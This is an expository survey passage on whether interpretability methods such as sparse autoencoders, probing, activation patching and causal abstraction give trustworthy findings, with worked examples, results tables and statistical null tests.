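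The figure of 7 to 9 percent makes the SAEs look worse than they are in one respect, because it counts a feature that almost never occurs as much as one that occurs constantly. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all occurrences. No feature was rare in the easier version, so rarity doesn't explain the SAEs' shortfall there. Real features also tend to occur together, whereas these were independent. Korznikov and colleagues ran the four designs on artificial data with correlated features from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), and TopK again came closest to the true features.

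Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the tests on real activations used three baselines, each with one part that training could not freely change. In the frozen decoder, the directions dᵢ are random and fixed. In the soft-frozen decoder, training can adjust the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the frozen encoder, the weights eᵢ are random and fixed, and training changes only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

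They trained these alongside normal SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The best baseline scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal BatchTopK SAE. On sparse probing it was 0.69 against 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 against 0.72. No single baseline did this well on everything:

| Score (BatchTopK) | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
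|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The random baselines are only partly random, so their results don't show that random features are as good as learned ones. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn to detect real concepts, even though its directions are arbitrary, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. Automated interpretability and sparse probing both depend on when features fire. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn directions. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a concept direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

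Only the frozen encoder has random firing patterns, and it did worse, with about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. Even so, its sparse probing score of 0.64 is closer to the normal SAE's 0.72 than to the 0.50 expected from guessing, probably because almost any concept will match a few of its 73,728 random features. Across two models, several layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Training therefore affects the scores, but weakly. An interpretability score of 0.90 means little without a partly random SAE's score on the same model for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

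### Splitting, absorption and disagreement between seeds

Even a well-trained SAE may divide concepts in ways that people would not. Larger SAEs often split a feature into narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their SAE with 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation" feature that splits into commas, periods and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general. Each narrower feature has low recall for the original concept, even though its precision may be excellent.

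Absorption is harder to notice. The general feature survives, but it stops firing wherever a more specific feature can fire in its place. The penalty on firing encourages this. Suppose a network represents a pedestrian as p + q, where p is the direction for "person" and q is whatever distinguishes pedestrians from other people. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. An SAE with separate features for p and q incurs a penalty of 2λ for each pedestrian. A single feature along p + q rebuilds the activation equally well with a penalty of only √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "pedestrian" feature that includes "person", while the separate "person" feature fires only for people who are not pedestrians. An engineer who checked these features against the rule that every pedestrian is a person would find that they violate it, even though the network's own activation contains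 both parts.

Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters, because nobody can dispute which words start with S. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a version in which they first find the few features that best predict the letter. They then look for words on which all of these features are off while another feature supplies at least 40 percent of the activation's "starts with S" signal. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that fails to fire in 3 of 10 cases because features for words such as "short" and "sound" fire instead. The absorption score is then 30 percent.

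Conversely, a general feature can replace the specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026), which also calls this absorption, calculates when the replacement lowers the SAE's loss. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present at once, each differs from a shared "fruit" direction by an amount α, and every feature that fires adds a penalty λ. Coding the fruits separately gives a loss of kλ. Using only the shared direction gives a loss of λ plus a reconstruction error of kα². The shared direction has the lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). Whether the SAE has an "apple" feature can thus depend on the researchers' choice of λ, even if the network's representation of apples stays the same.

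The features an SAE finds also depend partly on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features fired less often and tended to represent surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, against 11 percent for the stable features. Removing unstable features also harmed the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times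 as many. This is a reason to trust stable features more, though a rare feature that hardly affects average performance could still matter in an emergency.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in roughly the same part of activation space. This could happen if the SAEs represent the same information along different axes, much as one person might give directions using north and east and another using northeast and northwest. Neither set of axes would then be wrong, but no single axis could be called the network's concept. The shared region has an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole space, so the overlap narrows down the features' location only a little.

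The usual scores don't detect such differences. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations, many scores were already close to those of the full SAE. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of the features closely matched a feature of the full SAE after 5 million activations, and 29 percent did after 50 million. More data also did not consistently reduce absorption.

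### Tests against human annotations

Annotated images allow a more direct test. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs of birds labeled with attributes such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labeled with the objects in them. They trained SAEs on the activations of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and found the feature with the highest F1 for each label. To allow for splitting, they also tried groups of up to three features, which counted as firing if any member fired. Because a larger SAE is more likely to match a label by chance, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

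Groups of features consistently matched the labels better than single features did, as expected if SAEs split concepts. On the bird attributes, every SAE still scored well below a linear probe trained on the same activations. That gap may overstate the SAEs' shortcomings. Some of the probe's score may come from correlated cues, and an SAE feature gets no credit for matching something real that the annotators didn't list.

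Klotz and colleagues therefore also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They edited the images with an image-editing model and checked the results by hand. If an edit turns a bird's solid breast pattern into a spotted one, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. In the scenes, they removed an object such as an umbrella. Features that match a label only because of the background should not react to these edits.

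Larger SAEs often did better on the matching test but worse on the editing test. For TopK SAEs on birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Most designs showed a similar decline on the everyday scenes. Untrained SAEs did clearly worse than trained ones on both tests. Some older scores fail this check, including a common measure of how similar a feature's top images are, which barely distinguished the two.

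### What poor averages leave intact

These results concern SAEs as a whole, and a poor average doesn't show that any particular feature is meaningless. Templeton and colleagues make the best case for individual features. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and was the most active feature each time. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on activations from text. We wouldn't expect a feature that tracked only a pattern in English text to respond to other languages or to pictures.

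Another feature first stood out because it fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. It could have been a feature for Python or for typos. But it also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, which ruled out Python, and it didn't fire on typos in English prose, which ruled out typos in general. It also fired on division by zero and invalid inputs, where nothing was misspelled. Forcing it to a high value made the model report an error in correct code, and forcing it to a negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

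Someone who searches millions of features is bound to find a few with impressive top examples, and Templeton and colleagues say they picked the simpler features because their interpretations were clear. But luck can't easily explain why a feature also works on languages, pictures and kinds of error that played no part in choosing it. The engineers could test a "pedestrian" feature on the same hard cases they would use for a probe, and rely on it to the extent that it passes, even if the rest of the SAE scores badly.

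A missing feature, however, does not show that the network lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in the training data. An SAE trained on ordinary traffic might have no feature for a child in a dinosaur costume even if the network recognises one.

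## Does the network use the concept it encodes?

Probes and sparse autoencoders examine the activations of one layer, not what later layers do with them. Suppose a layer of the driving network has two neurons. The second responds to pedestrians, but the next layer calculates the braking signal from the first alone. A probe can find every pedestrian, yet changing the second neuron has no effect on the brakes. Training corrects only the output, so a network can keep information that doesn't affect it.

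In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe the general case, in which one part of the activation space contains the concept and later layers read only the other part. They think this could easily happen in practice, because in a space with many dimensions some linear function is likely to match some simple aspect of the world, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers test what the network uses by changing the activations during a run and seeing what happens to the output.

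### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked how well a network does its job once a concept is no longer decodable. If v is the direction of a linear probe, with length one, the formula for removing it from an activation h is

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

This subtracts the component of h along v. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 1), then v·h is 1.4 and h′ is (0.16, −0.12). The product v·h′ is zero for this and every other input, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them.

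After one direction is removed, a new probe may still find the concept along another. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its directions from the activations, and repeats on what is left until a new probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of the network on the changed activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

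They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy starts so high. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
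| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could tell where phrases end with far more than the 58.5 percent accuracy expected from always giving the more common answer, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part of speech lowered the network's accuracy by 32 points, while the random control lowered it by fewer than 5. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical dependency as important, but the evidence is poor because removing it meant removing 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random was almost as destructive.

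The results also depended on the task. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so the information may have had a small role after all. In this harder setting, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions (in one sentence BERT replaced "and" with "rotate"), but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns.

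Newer methods remove information more precisely. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than INLP did. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Removing a concept shows what the network can't do without it. Activation patching tests whether a concept can produce the behaviour. The engineers could take two simulated street scenes that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present, run the network on both and record the activations. They then run the empty scene again, but at one layer they replace a chosen part of the activation with its value from the pedestrian scene. The part can be a neuron, a group of neurons or a direction. For a direction v, the patched activation is

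h′ = h₁ + (v·h₂ − v·h₁)v,

where h₁ comes from the empty scene and h₂ from the one with the pedestrian. The later layers then run as usual.

If M measures how strongly the network brakes, Barez and colleagues define the recovery as

(M(patched) − M(empty)) / (M(pedestrian) − M(empty)).

Suppose M is 0.1 for the empty scene, 0.9 for the pedestrian scene and 0.7 after patching. The patch has recovered 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent, of the difference. If the two scenes produce almost the same braking, the denominator is close to zero and the score can be extreme. The score can also exceed 1 if the patched network brakes harder than the unpatched network does in the pedestrian scene.

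A high recovery shows that this part can make the network brake, but not that the network needs it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that other parts might work just as well. They recommend also patching in the opposite direction. The engineers would put the value from the empty scene into the pedestrian scene and check whether the network still brakes.

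### Testing a proposed algorithm

In an interchange test, researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be following and use it to predict how a specific change inside the network will affect the output. They replace an intermediate value in the algorithm with the value it takes on a different input, make the same swap in the network, and check whether the outputs agree. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction because the algorithm is supposed to be a simpler description of the causes at work in the network.

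*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network that receives four objects. It must answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

For the objects A, A, B, C, the algorithm answers "no" because only the left pair matches. For D, E, F, F, it also answers "no" because only the right pair matches. If the algorithm runs on the first input again but uses the left pair's result from the second, neither pair counts as matching, so it answers "yes". If some part of the network holds the left pair's result, copying that part's value from the second run into the first should make the network answer "yes" too. The network can't have copied this answer from either original run, since both gave "no". The interchange intervention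 accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The result for the left pair may not be stored in particular neurons, so researchers usually look for it with an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts an activation into new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. To test a variable, they convert both activations, swap the coordinates assigned to that variable, and convert back with φ⁻¹. They train φ to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. In most studies φ is linear and amounts to a rotation.

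### Scoring necessity and sufficiency

Barez and colleagues propose two scores for how much a behaviour depends on some part of a network:

necessity = 1 − M(part removed) / M(full network)

sufficiency = M(part alone) / M(full network).

M is now the average performance over a set of inputs. A part is "removed" when its values are replaced with reference values, such as activations from another input. To test sufficiency, the reference values replace everything outside the part instead.

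In a hypothetical test on 1,000 images of pedestrians in the road, the full network brakes for 900, a score of 0.90. With its "pedestrian" part removed, it brakes for 360, so the part's necessity is 1 − 0.36/0.90 = 0.60. With that part alone, it brakes for 540, so the part's sufficiency is 0.54/0.90 = 0.60.

These scores can hide large differences between images. Suppose that 600 images show daylight and 400 show night, and that the full network brakes for 540 of the daylight images and 360 of the night images. Without the part, it might never brake in daylight and brake exactly as before at night. The part alone would then account for all the daytime braking and none of the braking at night. Both scores would still be 0.60, so they don't show that the part contributes a little over half of the decision whenever the car brakes. An engineer who monitored the part to predict braking would get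 no useful warning at night.

Barez and colleagues also define behavioural coverage, the fraction of inputs on which removing the part changes M by at least a chosen amount. Coverage here is 54 percent. Listing the unaffected images would show that they include every night scene. If removal had weakened the braking from 0.90 to 0.36 in every image, necessity would still be 0.60, but coverage would be 100 percent.

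Neither score corrects for guessing. In a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, a network that can no longer do the task still scores 0.50 by guessing, so the part responsible would have a necessity of only 1 − 0.50/0.90 = 0.44. Large parts also tend to score higher because replacing more of a network does more damage. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each part with random parts of the same size.

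### Why interventions can mislead

A network may have several pathways to the same output. If either of two parts can trigger the brakes on its own, removing one doesn't affect braking, so each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. The engineers would have to remove both to see that braking depends on them. The 37 airplane units in Bau and colleagues' network may overlap in this way.

Removal can also be incomplete, because INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the concept from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Removal can take out too much as well, including correlated cues such as "upright figure" that the network uses instead of the concept. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels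 back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but not for grammatical dependency, where the removal had evidently destroyed other information too.

Interventions can also put a network into states that it would never reach on its own. Suppose v·h is about 5 for images with pedestrians and about 3 for all others. Projection sets it to 0, which no image produces, and the brakes may behave oddly for that reason alone. Replacing it with the average, 4, may be just as unrealistic. Patching uses a real value, 3 or 5, but combines it with the rest of another activation, and that combination may be new. Barez and colleagues describe this problem for Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a different prompt so that the language model describes its content. The insertion can push the model outside its normal range and distort the information.

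### A mapping that can fit anything

How strict an interchange test is depends on the alignment map φ. These tests seem to be the strictest of these methods because the network has to give the particular answer that the algorithm predicts. But Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

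Because each activation identifies its input, φ can in effect look up which inputs are involved in a swap. Because every answer has some activation that leads to it, φ⁻¹ can return one that produces the answer the algorithm would give. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, so the perfect score is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

The theorem proves that such a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. Each prompt in their language task names two people, describes one giving something to the other, and stops before the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a small invertible neural network as the map. With that map, models with random weights reached 100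 percent interchange accuracy. These models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

These perfect scores came from new test sentences that used names from the map's training data. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in that data. A flexible map can therefore pass an ordinary held-out test and still fail a more demanding one. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network is another useful check, for the same reason that control tasks are useful for probes.

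The usual reply is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they say, researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principle for deciding where to stop. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support to using linear maps. It reported no known case of a pretrained large language model that realises a variable of this kind non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. But researchers have mostly looked with linear tools. Linear maps are not entirely reliable either, since some scored higher on swaps than the network did on the task itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

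### Restricting the map in advance

Li and colleagues build such a restriction into their definition of a "world model". Let w be the state of the world, such as everything in a street, and let m(w) be a simplified description of it, such as where the pedestrians are. The network sees the street through a camera and produces an activation h at some layer. That layer contains a world model if

g(h) = m(w)

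for some function g, at least to a good approximation. Both g and m must come from classes of simple functions that the researchers choose beforehand. For g, the class might be all linear functions, or just the values of single neurons. For m, it might be anything that a human labeller can judge quickly. Without these limits, almost any layer would qualify.

They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same description from the input. If a linear function could locate the pedestrians from the camera pixels, the model would not count as learned. It is "emergent" only if no simple function can read the description from the output, because a network trained to report pedestrians must represent them. It is "causal" if the description determines some aspect of the output, such as whether the car brakes.

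Li and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's value tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When Radford and colleagues held it at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive text. The neuron influences the sentiment of the text but doesn't determine the next character, so this is a causal but incomplete world model. Li and colleagues mention that a later paper questioned the neuron's role.

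On ordinary inputs, a representation can appear to meet the causal condition even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a layer holds two copies of the concept "pedestrian" and the network uses only one to decide when to brake. The copies always agree on ordinary inputs, so the unused one predicts braking equally well. Li and colleagues therefore suggest checking the condition on activations that no ordinary input produces. This conflicts with the aim of keeping interventions realistic, but only an unnatural state can separate the two copies. Patching activations between nearly identical scenes keeps that state close to a natural one.

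### Features behind a probe and features behind the next word

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, examined how far a probe and a model's output depend on the same features. They used transcoders, which are related to SAEs but reconstruct what a layer computes instead of its activations. For each prompt, they traced which features raised the score of a linear probe, such as one for toxicity, and which raised the probability of the model's most likely next word. If a prompt quotes an insult from a harassment report, a probe should detect toxicity even if the model continues with a harmless word such as "removed".

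Palit and colleagues then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, either the probe's or the next word's. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features specific to the probe lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those specific to the next word changed that word every time but lowered the toxicity score only to 101.8. They conclude that the features responsible for a probe's score are "largely non-overlapping" with those that drive generation.

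However, removing the features shared by both traces lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-specific features did, and it changed the next word in 38 percent of cases. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-specific features lowered the truthfulness score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next word in 25 percent of cases, while removing the shared features lowered the score to 2.9. In the other model, Llama 3.2 1B, removing the probe-specific truthfulness features hardly affected the score.

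The study's design also makes it more likely to find a separation between the features the probe uses and those that affect the output. Features were classed as probe-specific because the trace did not link them to the next word, but they could still affect later words. The study shows that much of a probe's score can come from features with no role in the model's immediate output, but not that the model ignores toxicity when it writes.

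### How researchers word their findings

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see whether the wording matched the evidence. They sorted claims and evidence into three levels. The lowest level is that a pattern correlates with a concept or that a probe can decode it. The second is that an intervention changes the output on average. The third includes what would have happened on a particular input, and that a mechanism is the only one. Saying that a model "encodes" a concept after training a probe went two levels beyond the evidence, and patching some components and calling them "the circuit" went one level beyond it.

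The wording was stronger than the evidence in 53.5 percent of the 185 claims that could be scored. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement. But the figure depends heavily on how one reads certain words. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode the concept, and the scoring ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The rate fell to 47 percent when the most conventional phrases were no longer counted as overstatements.

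A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned the original labels. When the researchers ran it again through an automated procedure, it found a mismatch in only 41.9 percent of claims. Agreement among seven models on the strength of the wording was only moderate. Joshi and colleagues say their review measures the risk of misreading, not whether the findings are wrong.

Researchers disagree about what evidence justifies calling part of a network "necessary." Barez and colleagues measure necessity by removing a part and recording the average loss. Joshi and colleagues consider this kind of evidence too weak to show necessity, because it doesn't establish what would have happened on each input or rule out other pathways.

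Causal necessity, on either reading, relates a part of the network to a behaviour, whereas a necessary rule such as "every pedestrian is a person" relates two concepts. If removing the "pedestrian" state always stopped the car from braking, that state would be causally necessary for braking, but the network could still break the rule by representing something as a pedestrian and not as a person. The "pedestrian" and "person" states could also obey the rule on every image without playing any part in the braking.

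## How can a real finding be told from an artefact of the method?

All of these methods can return a convincing result when there is nothing to find. In a famous example from brain imaging, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling (*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*). A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small blocks, called voxels, and researchers test each one for activity that rises while the photographs are on display. The team counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce a signal that strong less than once in 1,000 tests. By that standard, the salmon had active voxels in its brain cavity and spinal column.

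With 130,000 tests, about 130 voxels should pass by chance. Once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none did. They found that about a quarter of comparable studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made no such correction. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and the article *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* in Scientific American credits it with changing how the field thinks about corrections.

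### Networks that have learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues treat networks with random weights as the equivalent of the dead salmon, and list many methods that "explain" them. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, can still look plausible after the weights are randomised. Probes have recovered grammatical information from random networks, and SAEs have found seemingly interpretable features in them. Researchers have also found circuits (small sets of connections that supposedly produce a behaviour) in random networks. Sutter and colleagues used alignment maps to fit an algorithm to models that could not do the task.

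In a small demonstration, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

The demonstration tested many directions in every layer, so some of those correlations may be luck, as with the salmon. But the probe has probably learned to do the task itself, from words such as "awful" and "great" that produce different activations even in an untrained network. Unlike a lucky correlation, it would succeed again on new reviews.

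### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues call ruling out random networks "a very low bar". They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like a pollster's percentage, which comes from a sample and has a margin of error. To do so, researchers must first specify a set of questions about the network, such as how much braking falls when some direction is removed. They must also specify which explanations they will consider, such as all single directions, and how they will measure error. The best explanation e is the one that minimises

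L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))].

Here q(C) is the true answer to a question q about the network C, Sₑ(q) is the answer the explanation predicts, D measures the difference, and E averages over the questions. Any method tests only some questions on some inputs, so it can only estimate the best explanation, and a different sample might give a different estimate.

More data doesn't always show which explanation is right. If either of two parts of the driving network can trigger the brakes, "part A does it" and "part B does it" may fit the results of every test equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. If a method must return one explanation, its random seed or settings will then determine which one. Méloux and colleagues think this causes most of the field's unstable results. They infer this from a pattern of failures and do not prove it for each method. The remedy is to run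 tests that distinguish between the explanations (here, removing both parts) or to allow fewer kinds of explanation.

### A null test, step by step

A null test compares a finding with what the same method produces when the finding should be absent. The first step is to choose a statistic, a number that should be high if the finding is real. Suppose the engineers train an SAE on the driving network, search its 1,000 features for the one that best matches the label "pedestrian", and get an F1 of 0.64. They then create 99 networks with the same architecture and random weights. For each, they record activations, train a new SAE, search its 1,000 features and keep the best F1. The p-value is

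p = (1 + n)/(B + 1),

where B is the number of null runs and n is how many of them scored at least as high as the real one. If 2 of the 99 untrained networks reach 0.64, p is 3/100, or 0.03. Without the added ones, a score that no null run matched would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of runs can justify.

The engineers have to repeat the search as well as the training. The best of 1,000 features will look good in almost any network, so a fair comparison is with the best of 1,000 in each untrained network, not with a typical feature.

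Méloux and colleagues applied this test to BERT, using 20 random versions of it. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers. The sentiment result does not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The trained model's advantage on sentiment grew in the later layers, and the test is hard to pass with so few random versions. The lowest possible p-value with 20 is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer can meet the usual limit of 0.05 only by beating all of them. No layer could have passed a correction for testing all 12 layers, which would take at least 239 random versions.

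A null with shuffled labels tests whether the activations are related to the concept at all, while a null with untrained networks tests whether training contributed to the relation. The shuffled null can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve equations from physics, where the concepts vary smoothly across space and time. Much of what an untrained network computes also varies smoothly. Shuffling a concept's values destroys the smoothness, so every concept passed easily. *PhysSAE* therefore repeated its whole method on untrained networks and on networks trained for other equations, and required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of those scores.

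The engineers would have the same problem with video. Pedestrians stay in view for many frames in a row, so any slowly changing signal, such as the brightness of the sky, might match the real labels better than it matches labels shuffled frame by frame. Swapping whole label sequences between trips would be a better null.

### Testing many features at once

Suppose the engineers want to know which of ten candidate features match "pedestrian". They use unrelated still images, shuffle the labels 999 times and calculate a p-value for each feature. Even if none of the features had anything to do with pedestrians, the chance that at least one would get a p-value of 0.05 or less is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, if the tests are independent. These are the six lowest p-values, with two kinds of corrected limit:

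| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Five of the ten features pass without correction. Two pass under the Bonferroni method, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests to keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 percent. Four pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which gives the feature at rank k a limit of 0.05 × k/10, finds the last feature in the ranking that meets its limit, and accepts that feature and all those above it. This standard is weaker because it allows false positives as long as they make up, on average, at most 5 percent of the accepted features. That is good enough for choosing features to study further, but an engineer who will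 rely on a single feature has more reason to use Bonferroni.

*ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for auditing which concepts networks rely on, used Bonferroni-corrected significance thresholds of 0.05/6 for a set of six tests and 0.05/8 for a set of eight. It repeated each test on five splits of the data. Because the splits shared participants, their results were not independent, so it required even the largest of the five p-values to fall below the threshold.

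Bennett and colleagues warn that such corrections do not fix inflated scores. If the engineers choose the feature with the highest F1 and report that score, it includes any luck that made it the highest. They need to measure the feature's F1 again on new images.

### Two careful analysts, two answers

Corrections for multiple testing account only for the tests an analyst ran, not for the different tests another competent analyst would have chosen. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter when researchers search for a circuit in GPT-2 small, where the task was again to name the person who receives something.

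Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make: the objective of the search, how to disable a connection, what to replace its values with, how to score the result, how large a circuit to accept, which prompt template to use and which seed. Every option came from a published implementation. The options combined into 18,480 possible analyses, but every analysis that used one of the search objectives crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the size rule. For the remaining 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. A company might file this kind of statement under the EU's AI Act.

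The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that led to a particular statement, and the sum covers all the statements. If ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 across three statements, the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 69 percent. Mahale's flip rate was 73.2 percent. The most common statement, from 41.1 percent of the analyses, named the early layers and a widely spread circuit. The next, from 28.5 percent, named the late layers and a small circuit.

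Repeating the analysis with several seeds, as is usual, would have revealed almost none of this. Fixing the seed, which here determined the sample of prompts, lowered the flip rate only to 73.1 percent. Fixing the scoring metric lowered it more than fixing any other single choice, but still left it at 59.4 percent.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, since some analyses kept 10 connections and others 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statements, the flip rate fell to 27.1 percent, against 38.2 percent for random circuits, so the searches do find something. But the circuits were not simply different descriptions of one mechanism. The median pair shared 4 percent of their connections, and the prompts one circuit answered correctly barely predicted which ones another would.

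The 73 percent gives every surviving combination in the grid equal weight, but real analysts tend to use popular settings, so two of them might agree more often. One scoring metric also accounts for 52 percent of the surviving analyses, because the size rule eliminated most of the others. The study covers only one small model and one task. In the view of Méloux and colleagues, two analysts who use different metrics are asking different questions, so both could be right. That would not help someone who reads only "the behaviour arises in the early layers" in a safety file. Mahale suggests that anyone filing such a statement should list the defensible analyses and report what share of them support it. Even the study's loosest tolerance required a share of 80 percent.

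### Five things to measure

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability findings on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of changing those parts? | Correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of inputs on which they matter |
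| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not affect it? | Agreement between seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Necessity and sufficiency scores |
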